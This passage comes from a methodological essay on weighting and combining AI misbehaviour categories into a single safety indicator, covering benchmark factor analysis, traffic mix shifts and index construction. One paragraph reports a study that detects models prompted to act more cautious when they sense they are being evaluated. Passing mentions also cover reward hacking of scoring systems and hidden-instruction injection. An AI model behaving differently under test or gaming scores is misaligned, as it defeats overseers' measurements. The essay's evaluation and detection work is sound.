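If the evaluator drops severity from the last formula, the weights are each category's share of the old version's flags. These weights suit someone who wants to know how often users will run into misbehaviour of any kind. When the changes are small, the indicator is close to the percentage change in the total number of flags. In case A the total rises 14%, from 865 to 983, while the indicator shows 9%, because the case includes an 80% fall, which is too large for the approximation to be close.

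With frequency weights, common, mild behaviours can outweigh rare, serious ones. In GPT-5.2's live traffic, fabricated facts were about 300 times as common as extremist content. An evaluator who wanted these two categories to count equally would have to rate one extremist reply as about 300 times as harmful as one fabricated fact.

Precision weights come from the pooled analysis of medical trials, where large trials count more than small ones. Each category's weight is proportional to one over its squared standard error:

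$$w_k = \frac{1/s_k^2}{\sum_j 1/s_j^2}, \qquad \text{standard error of the indicator} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j 1/s_j^2}} .$$

This weighted mean is the most precise one possible if every category has really changed by the same factor and the errors are independent. In case A it gives a log ratio of 0.139, a 15% rise, with a standard error of 0.047. The z-score is about 3.0, so the combined rise is statistically significant even though none of the nine individual rises was.

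Category 3, with 200 and 236 flags, gets 24% of the weight, and category 10, with 35 and 7, gets 1.3%. The low weight helps here because category 10 is the faulty one. But a rare behaviour gets little weight whether or not its grader works, because $1/s_k^2$ equals $x_{\text{old}}x_{\text{new}}/(x_{\text{old}}+x_{\text{new}})$, which is always less than the smaller of the two counts. Rare behaviours are often the most serious. In ChatGPT, extremism, unsafe help with self-harm and sexual content involving minors all had live rates below 13 per 100,000. In case B, where category 10 really triples, the precision-weighted indicator has a z-score of only 1.4, although the category's own z-score is 5.6.

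Another problem is that the weights depend on the new counts, so a category loses weight when its rate falls and gains weight when its rate rises. Starting from 35 flags, a fivefold rise gets five times the unnormalised weight of a fivefold fall. The broken grader in case A lost most of its influence this way. The evaluator can prevent this by setting the weights from the old version's counts alone, which amounts to using frequency weights. The indicator then drops to 0.090 and its z-score falls from 3.0 to 1.9, so part of the original z-score came from using weights that depended on the new counts.

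Analysts of medical trials often assume that the true effects differ from trial to trial, so they add the variance of those effects, $\tau^2$, to each squared standard error before taking the inverse. With $\tau = 0.3$, category 10's weight in case A rises to 4.7% and the indicator falls to 0.075. As $\tau$ grows, the weights approach equality. Behaviour categories rarely all change by the same factor, so this version is usually more appropriate, but its weights still don't measure how much a behaviour matters. It seems best to use precision to judge how certain a result is, and to choose the importance weights on other grounds.

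### Discounting categories that overlap

If two categories largely record the same conduct, equal weights count it twice. Inverse-covariance weights reduce this. The economist Michael Anderson used them in 2008 to combine many outcomes from studies of early-childhood programmes. With $C$ the matrix of covariances between the categories and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones, the weights are

$$\mathbf w = \frac{C^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^{\top} C^{-1}\mathbf 1}.$$

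If the categories are uncorrelated, these weights equal the precision weights. In a hypothetical example, three categories have equal variances, and the first two have a correlation of 0.81 with each other and 0.18 with the third. The first two get 26.5% of the weight each and the third gets 47%, so the overlapping pair together gets 53%, only slightly more than the third category alone.

The formula can produce negative weights. If two categories have standard errors of 0.1 and 0.3 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 1.27 and −0.27, so a rise in the second behaviour would lower the indicator. The negative weight makes sense as error correction, because the noisy category helps to estimate the error in the precise one, but it is hard to defend in a measure of misbehaviour. The evaluator should rule out negative weights or merge categories that overlap this strongly.

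Correlation between two behaviours is also a questionable reason to give either one less weight. Encouraging dependence on the model and reinforcing delusions may become more common together, but both would still harm users. Reducing the weight is justified when two graders flag the same replies for the same conduct, which the evaluator can check by counting the replies that both flagged.

### Weights from a shared tendency

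Factor analysis starts from the assumption that a few unobserved tendencies cause many behaviours. With one tendency $F$, the change in each category is

$$d_k = \lambda_k F + e_k ,$$

where the *loading* $\lambda_k$ describes how strongly the category follows $F$, and $e_k$ is everything else, with variance $\psi_k$. The best weights for estimating $F$ are proportional to $\lambda_k/\psi_k$. They suit an evaluator who wants to know how far a shared tendency has moved.

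Loadings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would produce exactly the correlations in the last example. These loadings give the first two categories 49% of the weight each and the third 2%, whereas inverse-covariance weighting gave the third 47%. The third category can therefore be almost irrelevant or the most important of the three, depending on whether its independence is treated as extra information or as a sign that it measures something else. A grave behaviour that is only weakly correlated with the others would barely affect an indicator built on factor weights.

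Item response theory applies a similar idea to single test questions. It comes from the testing of people, and its most common version estimates the probability that test-taker $m$ passes item $j$ as

$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}} .$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the test-taker's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is its *discrimination*, which determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that difficulty. The estimate of $\theta_m$ weights each item's answer in proportion to $a_j$. An item that every model passes gives almost no information about how the models differ.

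### Eight benchmarks, 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of this theory to safety tests so far. The researchers collected answers from 192 chat models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks, with one answer per item from each model. Five benchmarks contain harmful requests that a model should refuse (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB). OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, Health-ORSC tests harm that depends on context, and TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true.

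Even 192 models are a small sample by the standards of psychology, so the estimates are unstable. When the team used half of the models to estimate the discrimination of AdvBench items and picked the 25 highest, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding mild prior assumptions about the parameters raised this to 68%.

The team then estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

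- *Refusal strictness* links HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB. The abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard sits at the opposite end of the same factor, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with those two, so models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones.
- *Truthfulness* links TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01).
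- *Contextual harm* links AdvBench and Health-ORSC. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

One factor seems clearly too few, because a separate analysis of the individual items also rejected a single factor. The third factor is less certain. Two factors scored best on one standard criterion in the item analysis, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that the team scored by searching the replies for set phrases, so the factor that links them may partly reflect the scoring method. Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests to refuse, is oddly grouped with truthfulness. The researchers caution that their names for the factors only summarise which benchmarks go together.

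### Shorter tests and changed models

Knowing which items discriminate makes shorter tests possible. The information an item gives about a model of ability $\theta$ is $a_j^2 P_j(1-P_j)$, which is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. The team chose 25 items for each factor and tested them on models it had not used to choose them. The short tests ranked these models in almost the same order as the full benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 items reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so selecting the items helped a lot with truthfulness and very little with contextual harm.

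An adaptive test picks each item according to the answers so far. With ten items, it estimated the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items did, at 1 to 3% of the cost of the full tests. With 50 items, this advantage disappeared, and random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. A developer who can run a few hundred prompts per benchmark has little reason to use the adaptive method.

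Outsiders can also use the fitted model to check whether a company has changed the AI model behind an API (the interface through which customers' software uses it). A 40-item test could tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had similar abilities but typically differed on about a thousand items, so the researchers also compared answers item by item. They queried 16 API endpoints again with 500 items each and correctly matched 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them to earlier answers.

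They also found one endpoint whose TruthfulQA results differed from those of two months before on 33.6% of the items. This looks like a silent change, because repeated sampling had led them to expect 2%. They could not have interpreted the 33.6% without measuring that endpoint's normal variation, since ordinary disagreement between repeated runs varies a great deal. Its median across endpoints was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, whose scoring method is sensitive to small differences in wording.

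Finally, the team tested whether the method can catch a model that behaves unusually well in response to signs that it is being tested. A system prompt told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item, only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. A *person-fit* statistic, which measures how improbable a pattern of answers is for a test-taker of that ability, caught 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of the triggered runs, with false alarms for 10% of honest models. It caught only 35% of the runs where the model was cautious on every item, because such a model resembles an ordinary strict one. A comparison with the model's own earlier ability caught 84% of these runs. All of these models were following a prompt, and a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

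### What three factors mean for a single indicator

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that an unweighted average of these benchmarks is misleading, because it counts similar benchmarks repeatedly and hides the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. With equal weights, the four benchmarks on refusal strictness would get half of the total weight. Giving each factor a third of the weight, divided among its benchmarks, would remove the repetition.

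The trade-off between avoiding harmful replies and avoiding needless refusals is harder to deal with. If a new version refuses more requests of all kinds, it gives fewer harmful replies but more needless refusals, and the two changes can cancel out in the indicator.

One solution is to reverse the sign of OR-Bench-Hard, so that a higher score means a stricter model on every refusal benchmark. The team found that 25 adaptively chosen items then recovered the combined ranking on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with a correlation of 0.96, up from 0.79. This makes it easier to detect that a model has become stricter, but not to judge whether it has improved, because a model that refused everything would get the top score. An evaluator who wants to do both should keep needless refusals out of the main indicator and report them next to it. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national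 security and public safety, for example, ranks models by their average risk score and gives the over-refusal score in parentheses.

Even a single benchmark can measure several abilities. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out answers clearly better than any with a single ability. The copyright ability was the most distinct of the three, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the language model has memorised it. When the researchers matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall ability, 13 items still favoured one company's models. When they matched the models within each of the three kinds of request, only one item did. They note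 that this does not rule out real differences between the companies.

All of this evidence compares models from many developers, and changes between successive versions of one model may follow a different pattern. For example, a developer might reduce needless refusals and harmful replies at the same time. Until someone repeats the analysis on a long series of versions of one model, the three factors are a reasonable basis for grouping categories into three sub-indicators, but a weak one for setting precise weights.

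### How published scores are weighted

Stanford's *HELM Safety* leaderboard, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, gives five benchmarks equal weight. It averages a model's scores on them, which are scaled from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. A social bias benchmark with 58,492 questions and a set of 100 obviously unsafe prompts each count for a fifth of the overall score.

The AILuminate benchmark, from the industry association MLCommons, covers twelve hazards, ranging from defamation to indiscriminate weapons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). It gives a system one of five grades overall and for each hazard, based on the percentage of replies that violate its standard. A system is graded "Poor" if that percentage is more than three times a reference system's, "Fair" if it is more than 1.5 times, "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 times, and "Very Good" if it is less than 0.5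 times. "Excellent" requires a violation rate below 0.1%. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference combines two of the best-performing open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

A grade of this kind is a log ratio against a fixed standard, cut into broad bands. That suits a buyer but not someone looking for changes, because a model's violation rate could almost triple, from just above half the reference rate to just under 1.5 times it, without the model losing its "Good" grade. A percentage of violating replies also gives an indiscriminate-weapons violation the same weight as a defamatory sentence, and hazards with more prompts count more in any percentage taken over all replies.

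iAfrica reports separate rates for each benchmark in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, the public tracker with 17 indicators. GPT-6.2 Astra was the least likely to exploit gaps in a scoring system, while Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest to compromise with instructions hidden in the content it processes, at 2.3%. Their order in a combined score could therefore depend on the weights. The tracker also covers excessive use of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and it would be strange to weight wasted tokens as heavily as manipulation of users.

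### Stated weight and actual influence

A category's weight is not the same as its influence on the result. In case A, category 10 has 10% of the weight under the equal scheme, but its fall makes up 53% of all movement, counting rises and falls alike. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli made this point in 2013 about composite indicators such as university rankings. They proposed to measure a component's influence by the share of the indicator's variance that it explains by itself:

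$$I_k = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\bigl(E[S \mid d_k]\bigr)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)} .$$

If the relation is linear, the share of the indicator's variance that a category explains is the squared correlation between the category's change and the indicator. If two independent categories have equal weights and their log ratios typically vary by 0.6 and 0.2 from one version to the next, the first explains 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the variance and the second explains 10%. To give them equal influence, the evaluator would have to weight them 25% and 75%.

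HELM Safety probably has a similar imbalance. Stewart and colleagues found that nearly every model passed nearly every item on three of its five benchmarks, with average pass rates between 92 and 94% (for XSTest, on the harmful prompts only). The average on HarmBench was 67%. Each benchmark has a stated weight of a fifth, but scores that hardly differ between models have little effect on the ranking. HarmBench therefore probably has much more than a fifth of the influence, though Stewart and colleagues did not calculate this.

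Equal influence is not always desirable. If fabricated search results really vary more than other behaviours, they may deserve more influence on the indicator. The evaluator should calculate $I_k$ for past versions mainly to find out whether the indicator in practice measures only one or two categories. The estimates will be rough with fewer than ten past versions.

### Redrawing the weights

Since no set of weights is uniquely correct, the evaluator should check how much the conclusion depends on the choice. The OECD's handbook on composite indicators recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis. The evaluator draws thousands of sets of weights at random, recomputes the indicator with each, and reports how often the conclusion changes.

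In case A, when weights are drawn uniformly from all non-negative sets that sum to one, the indicator is negative in 44% of draws. The data therefore do not determine whether misbehaviour has increased, and an evaluator who reported only one weighting scheme would have hidden this. If the evaluator confirms that the grader for category 10 broke and excludes that category, the nine remaining log ratios are all positive, so the indicator is positive whatever the weights.

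The result is less extreme for the twenty live rates from ChatGPT, which rose by an average of 16% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 18% of completely random sets of weights would turn this rise into a fall, but fewer than 1% would if each weight differed from equal weighting by only about 30%. So the rise is fairly robust to mild disagreement about the categories' importance, but not to every view an expert might hold. These shares of weight sets leave out chance errors in the rates, which the evaluator can include by resampling users and redrawing weights in the same run.

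It is better to draw weights from the sets that individual experts proposed, with some variation around each, than to draw them completely at random. Random draws include many sets that nobody would defend, such as ones that give almost no weight to sexual content involving minors. The same run can vary other debatable choices, such as how much to trim and whether to merge overlapping categories. If the direction of the overall change still flips in a sizeable share of the draws, the result depends more on the experts' disagreement about severity than on anything a larger sample could resolve, and the evaluator should report which categories the experts would have to agree on.

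## Checking whether the weights still hold

Using fixed weights assumes that the experts would still judge severity as they did, that users still divide their requests among tasks in the same way, and that the noise and correlations used to estimate any of the weights haven't changed. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and detecting each failure requires different data.

Importance weights act between categories, while traffic weights act inside each category's rate. Suppose tasks of type $t$ account for a share $q_t$ of the replies, and the model shows behaviour $k$ in a share $r_{kt}$ of its replies to them. The category's overall rate is then

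$$p_k = \sum_t q_t\, r_{kt}.$$

A mix shift changes the shares $q_t$, and usually $p_k$ with them.

### Severity judgements

A behaviour's harm depends on how people use the model, so severity points can go out of date even if they were right when set. A false claim to have finished a task matters less if the user checks every reply. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use its Claude models. In its June 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026), the median conversation that produces a blog post or article in the chat and Cowork products has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. Experts who had the chat product in mind when they rated false claims of completion might give them more points today.

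The evaluator can check the weights directly by asking the experts to rate the same example replies again, without seeing the points they gave last time. Some will answer differently just because people are inconsistent, so the evaluator should also have them repeat the exercise after a week or two, as a null test to measure this inconsistency. If the panel's strictest members leave, the average falls even though nobody has changed their mind, so the evaluator should compare only experts who took part both times.

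Weights based on total harm also go out of date because they multiply the experts' points by each behaviour's rate in the old version. Calculator hacking roughly tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so its unnormalised weight in the next comparison would be about three times as large even if the experts' points stayed the same.

### Estimated weights

Precision weights, inverse-covariance weights and factor loadings all come from past data, so they can become outdated. A category becomes noisier when its behaviour becomes rarer. Two categories can become less correlated if the developer trains away one behaviour but not the other, or if a new grader stops flagging both in the same reply.

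Correlations between chance errors are easy to check, because resampling users produces new estimates at every comparison. Factor weights depend on correlations between real changes from one version to the next, which are much harder to check. If the changes in two categories had a correlation of 0.6 over ten versions and 0.2 over the next ten, the difference would have a z-score of only about 0.9. Few developers have twenty comparable versions, so an evaluator will rarely be able to tell whether factor weights still hold.

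Even if the weights stay frozen, the evaluator should recalculate the indicator's standard error every time, because an outdated one can cause false alarms. Outdated precision weights mostly just make the indicator somewhat less precise. With ten equally weighted and equally noisy categories, a rise in the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the standard error 32% larger. A z-score of 2.2 based on the old correlation would be 1.7 based on the new one.

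### A rising rate from an improving model

Changes in traffic can do more damage, as an invented example with two types of task shows. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Invented example | Old rate | New rate | Old share of use | New share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 10 | 9 | 60% | 30% |
| Coding | 50 | 45 | 40% | 70% |
| All tasks | 26 | 34.2 | 100% | 100% |

The new model misbehaves 10% less often than the old one on both advice and coding tasks. Its overall rate is still 32% higher, because users now mostly ask for code and both models misbehave five times as often on coding as on advice. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. With the old shares of 60% advice and 40% coding, the new model's rate would be $0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 45 = 23.4$, which is 10% lower than the old model's.

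The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way of splitting such a change in 1955. For a single category it is

$$p^{\text{new}} - p^{\text{old}} = \underbrace{\sum_t \bigl(q_t^{\text{new}} - q_t^{\text{old}}\bigr)\,\frac{r_t^{\text{old}} + r_t^{\text{new}}}{2}}_{\text{mix effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_t \bigl(r_t^{\text{new}} - r_t^{\text{old}}\bigr)\,\frac{q_t^{\text{old}} + q_t^{\text{new}}}{2}}_{\text{model effect}} .$$

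To get the mix effect, multiply each change in share by the average of the two rates and add the results: $-0.3 \times 9.5 + 0.3 \times 47.5 = 11.4$. The model effect is the sum of each change in rate times the average of the two shares: $-1 \times 0.45 - 5 \times 0.55 = -3.2$. The two effects add up to the rise of 8.2.

Taking averages is a convention. If the evaluator changes the model first and the traffic second, the model effect is −2.6 and the mix effect is 10.8. In the opposite order, they are −3.8 and 12.0. Kitagawa's formula averages the results from the two orders. Here, the signs are the same whichever method is used.

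Anthropic's June report gives a real example of this decomposition, although it compares products rather than versions. On a five-point scale of how much users leave to the model's judgement, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs.

For this calculation, the evaluator needs each task type's share of conversations and the rate of misbehaviour within that type, for both versions. The same classifier must sort all the conversations. The types only have to separate tasks on which the model misbehaves at different rates. If advice and coding had the same rate, a shift between them would not change the overall rate.

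The shares alone also limit how much a mix shift can explain. If the rate within each type stays the same, the overall rate can't change by a larger factor than the share that changed most. In the example, the share of coding rose by a factor of 1.75, so the mix shift could not have doubled the overall rate. It raised the rate by a factor of 1.46. The limit covers only shifts between the listed types, and a shift within coding, say from small scripts to whole applications, could raise the overall rate further.

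With deployment simulation, the evaluator can get the same decomposition without classifying any tasks. Both model versions answer prefixes from the old and new deployments, which gives four rates.

| Invented example, rate per 100,000 replies | Prefixes from the old deployment | Prefixes from the new deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Old model answers | 26 | 38 |
| New model answers | 23.4 | 34.2 |

Differences down a column show the effect of the model, and differences across a row show the effect of the traffic. However, prefixes from the new deployment contain the new model's own earlier replies, so differences across a row reflect those replies as well as users' choice of task. Comparing only first messages would avoid this, but would miss problems that appear only later in a conversation.

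### Old shares or new shares

Shared prefixes prevent a mix shift from passing for a change in the model, but the evaluator still has to decide which deployment's prefixes to use. Economists have the same problem with prices, since people buy different things from one year to the next. A *Laspeyres* index keeps the old quantities, a *Paasche* index uses the new ones, and a *Fisher* index is the geometric mean of the two. With rates in place of prices and shares of use in place of quantities, they are

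$$L = \frac{\sum_t q_t^{\text{old}} r_t^{\text{new}}}{\sum_t q_t^{\text{old}} r_t^{\text{old}}}, \qquad P = \frac{\sum_t q_t^{\text{new}} r_t^{\text{new}}}{\sum_t q_t^{\text{new}} r_t^{\text{old}}}, \qquad F = \sqrt{L\,P}.$$

For a summary indicator, the evaluator would use the logarithm of one of these as the category's log ratio. All three agree in the advice-and-coding example because both rates fell by 10%, but they can disagree if the model improves on one type of task and gets worse on another. Suppose the shares change as before, but the advice rate falls from 10 to 5 and the coding rate rises from 50 to 55.

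| Invented example | Overall rate, unadjusted | Old shares (Laspeyres) | New shares (Paasche) | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates fall by 10% | +32% | −10% | −10% | −10% |
| Advice falls by half, coding rises by 10% | +54% | −3.8% | +5.3% | +0.6% |

In the second case, the new model is better for the people who used the old one but worse for its current users. Fisher's +0.6% does not measure the change for either group. Its advantage is that it treats the two versions alike, so swapping them turns the index into its reciprocal.

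Before release, only the old shares are known, so a release decision must use the Laspeyres index. After release, the Paasche index reflects the tasks people now bring. I would not publish the Fisher index in place of either. If Laspeyres and Paasche show a change in the same direction, the choice of shares hardly matters. Otherwise, the evaluator should report advice and coding separately.

When the new shares are known, the evaluator can also update old results with little extra work by keeping the old prefixes and multiplying each flag by the new share of its task type divided by the old share, here 0.5 for advice and 1.75 for coding. The result is less precise than a fresh sample would give. In 100,000 replies the old model would have 6 flags on advice and 20 on coding, which reweighting turns into a rate of 38 per 100,000 with a relative standard error of about 21%. A fresh sample of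 the same size with the new shares would have an error of about 16%. Reweighting also can't account for a task that nobody brought to the old model.

### Updating the shares at every step

After several releases, the original shares may describe a product nobody uses any more. Economists often handle this by *chaining*. They compare each period only with the one before, use up-to-date weights for each comparison, and multiply the results.

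Chained comparisons can accumulate an error called *chain drift*. In the second case, advice fell from 10 to 5 and coding rose from 50 to 55. If the next release undoes both changes and the shares return to 60% and 40%, everything is as it was at the start. The first Laspeyres comparison gives $25/26 = 0.962$, and the second, which starts from shares of 30% and 70%, gives $38/40 = 0.95$. Their product is 0.913, so the chained index wrongly shows a fall of almost 9%. After four such cycles, it would show a fall of 30%.

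A chained Fisher index returns exactly to 1 in this example because the second step reverses the first. It can still drift if the cycle passes through three or more states, though usually by less. Seasonal use makes such cycles likely, and with monthly chaining the error could grow twelve times a year.

A developer that has kept an old model can have it answer this month's prefixes, whereas economists cannot go back and buy last year's goods at last year's prices. A direct comparison with one fixed reference version involves no chain and therefore no drift. It seems best to chain only when the reference version is no longer available, and then only on the dates when the weights change anyway.

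### How fast use changes

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, analysed one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. Writing fell from 36% of use in July 2024 to 24% a year later, and technical help fell from 12% to about 5%. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, while practical guidance stayed at about 29%.

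By the limit above, a fall in technical help from 12% to 5% could by itself reduce the overall rate of a behaviour by up to 58%, if the behaviour occurred only in technical help. A reduction of that size, a factor of 2.4, would count among the large changes (a factor of 1.5 or more) on which Williams and colleagues judged their forecasts.

The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% between June 2024 and June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found that this happened mainly because existing users changed what they did, and less because new users joined. An evaluator therefore can't hold traffic constant by following a fixed group of accounts.

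More recent figures suggest the change has slowed. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), OpenAI's Signals series puts writing at 34.1% of messages in July 2024, 25.7% in June 2025 and 21.4% in September 2026. The share fell by about 0.8 percentage points a month in the first period and 0.3 in the second.

Claude's traffic can change faster. An earlier Economic Index report by Anthropic (2026), published in March, found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter holidays and notes that new sign-ups brought in more casual users. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which follows 73,852 volunteers in the United States, also found a holiday effect, with questions to ChatGPT about schoolwork falling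 by half over the winter break.

How people use a model also changes within a week. Anthropic's June Economic Index report, which used continuous sampling instead of the earlier seven-day samples, found that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If a behaviour were three times as common in personal conversations as in others, its rate would be about 17% higher at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Comparing live traffic from that week in April with a week in May would therefore include this change in use.

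These figures cover particular products, and tasks can move between products. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help may have declined in ChatGPT because programmers moved to coding agents and the API. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, and the company cautions that the dataset probably underrepresents business and technical use. An evaluator who took traffic weights from it would give coding too little weight in an indicator meant to cover all uses of the model.

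### Whether a better model attracts different tasks

The release may have caused some of the mix effect, since people may bring more code because the new model writes better code. Subtracting the mix effect from the change, as we have done so far, assumes that users' choices don't depend on the model.

There is reasonable evidence that the mix of requests changes over time and differs between models available on the same day. When ChatGPT gained new image-generation features in spring 2025, requests involving images and other media rose sharply. After the peak, their share stayed at around 7%, up from 2% the previous July. Anthropic's March report shows that users choose models by task. Among paying Claude.ai users, 55% of computing and mathematical tasks went to Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, compared with 45% of educational tasks.

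The size of the effect is much less certain, because better models tend to arrive with new features and new users. Anthropic noted this problem in its September 2025 report, which could not separate these causes in eight months of changes on Claude.ai. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that old traffic may not match a more capable model's traffic, and that their results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

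A developer could measure the effect by giving the new version to a random half of its users for a month or two. In the invented example, coding might rise from 40% to 50% of use among people who keep the old model and from 40% to 70% among those who get the new one. The new model would then have caused 20 points of the 30-point rise, since the other 10 also occurred without it.

| Invented example | Coding share | Overall rate | Change |
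|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, before the trial | 40% | 26 | |
| Old model, during the trial | 50% | 30 | +4.0 from outside causes |
| New model, if its users had kept the 50% share | 50% | 27 | −3.0 from better behaviour |
| New model, during the trial | 70% | 34.2 | +7.2 from tasks it attracted |

The new model behaves 10% better on any given task, yet releasing it raises the rate of misbehaviour by 14%, from 30 to 34.2. The evaluator should leave out the attracted tasks when testing whether training made the model behave worse, but include them when estimating whether its release will lead to more misbehaviour per reply.

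A trial like this misses people who join the service because of the new model, since nobody can assign them to a group before they arrive. Outsiders can't run such a trial, but they can compare monthly shares before and after a release. If the release is in September, though, the start of the school year could also change the shares.

### Joining two series

Evaluators also sometimes have to change the measurement itself. The standard solution is an overlap, in which they measure the same version with both the old and new methods.

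Suppose a new grader replaces an old one (the numbers are again invented). On the same 100,000 replies from version 2, the old grader flags 40 and the new one flags 60. On version 3, the new grader flags 66. The new grader's count has risen by 10%, from 60 to 66, but comparing 66 with the old grader's 40 would suggest a rise of 65%. To continue the old series, the evaluator multiplies the new figures by $40/60$, which puts version 3 at 44.

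The factor of $40/60$ has its own chance error, which affects every later value in the joined series. Its relative standard error would be about 20% if the graders had judged separate samples. If they judge the same replies, and the new grader flags all 40 that the old one flagged plus 20 more, the error is only 9%.

Running both the old and new methods on two model versions is better than on one, because it shows whether the same conversion factor fits both. OpenAI's revised figures for sexual content involving minors raised GPT-5.2's failure rate 5.8-fold but left GPT-5.4's unchanged, so no single factor fits. An evaluator who compared the methods only on GPT-5.2 would have multiplied all the old failure rates by 5.8, and one who compared them only on GPT-5.4 would have changed none of them. When the factors differ this much, the only sound remedy is to remeasure every version with the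 new method.

The same problem affects usage data. Signals uses the same classifier prompts as the study by Chatterji and colleagues, but the two series give different figures for information-seeking messages.

| Share of messages seeking information | July 2024 | Mid-2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 14% | 24% | |
| Signals, version 3.0 | 16.7% | 18.3% | 20.2% |

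Continuing the first series with Signals would show a fall from 24% to 20.2% after mid-2025, although Signals itself shows a rise. Scaling one series by a constant can't reconcile them, because Signals is higher at the start and lower a year later. Their sampling methods differ, but as Search Engine Journal notes, OpenAI's release gives no reason for the discrepancy. Every Signals update so far has revised earlier months, so traffic weights taken from Signals need a version number.

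Changes to the list of categories also need an overlap, in which the evaluator computes the same comparison with both lists and publishes the difference. When a category is split, its parts can share its old weight, but the indicator may still change. For example, the separate log ratios for hate and harassment average 0.45 when weighted equally, while the merged category's was 0.33. Dividing the weight in proportion to their old rates gives 0.28, which is closer but not equal.

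Adding a category reduces the weights of the others, and it can happen after the behaviour has already changed. If an evaluator had added calculator hacking only after GPT-5.1's release, without grading GPT-5's stored replies, the series would have started at the higher level and missed the rise from almost nothing. Price indices have a similar weakness because statisticians often add new products only after their steepest price falls.

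When a category is dropped, its weight is usually divided among the remaining categories in proportion to their existing weights. If a behaviour has fallen to zero, its grader should keep running in case the behaviour returns, even if dropping it seems reasonable.

### A rule for updating the weights

An evaluator who can change the weights at any time can also choose the result, as the four weighting schemes for case A showed. Evaluators therefore have to set the rule for changing the weights before anyone sees how the new version behaves.

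The first part of the rule is a review schedule. Severity points could be reviewed once a year and traffic shares twice a year. Each set of shares would be averaged over the previous twelve months so that every season counts once. These shares would be on average six months old when they take effect and twelve months old when they are replaced. By then, writing's share of ChatGPT use would be off by 3 or 4 percentage points at the recent pace of change, or by about 9 at the pace of 2024–25. Narrow task types need larger samples because series based on few messages vary more, as OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* warns about Signals.

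The new weights must be final before anyone grades the new version's replies. If the version is released before the weights are final, that comparison uses the old weights, even if everyone agrees they are out of date. A Paasche index uses the new shares, which nobody knows before release, so the evaluator can instead fix the classifier, the list of task types and the measurement period in advance. The period could be the second and third full months after release, for example.

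For the first comparison after each weight update, the evaluator publishes the indicator with both the old and the new weights. If the two values differ in sign, readers can see that the conclusion depends on the update. For later comparisons, the evaluator needs only the new weights and joins the new series to the old one where they overlap.

The evaluator should change a figure after seeing the results only to correct a mistake, and should then publish the original next to the correction. If a serious new behaviour turns up between two update dates, the evaluator should report its rate separately straight away, and can wait until the next fixed date to add it to the indicator and give it a weight.

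## Deciding whether behaviour has really changed

An evaluator can decide whether the new version differs from the old one by adding up the evidence from all ten categories or by looking for the largest single change. The two approaches lead to different verdicts on the invented data. In case A, nine z-scores lie between 0.4 and 1.7 and the tenth is −3.9. In case B, nine are zero and the tenth is 5.6.

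### Adding up the evidence

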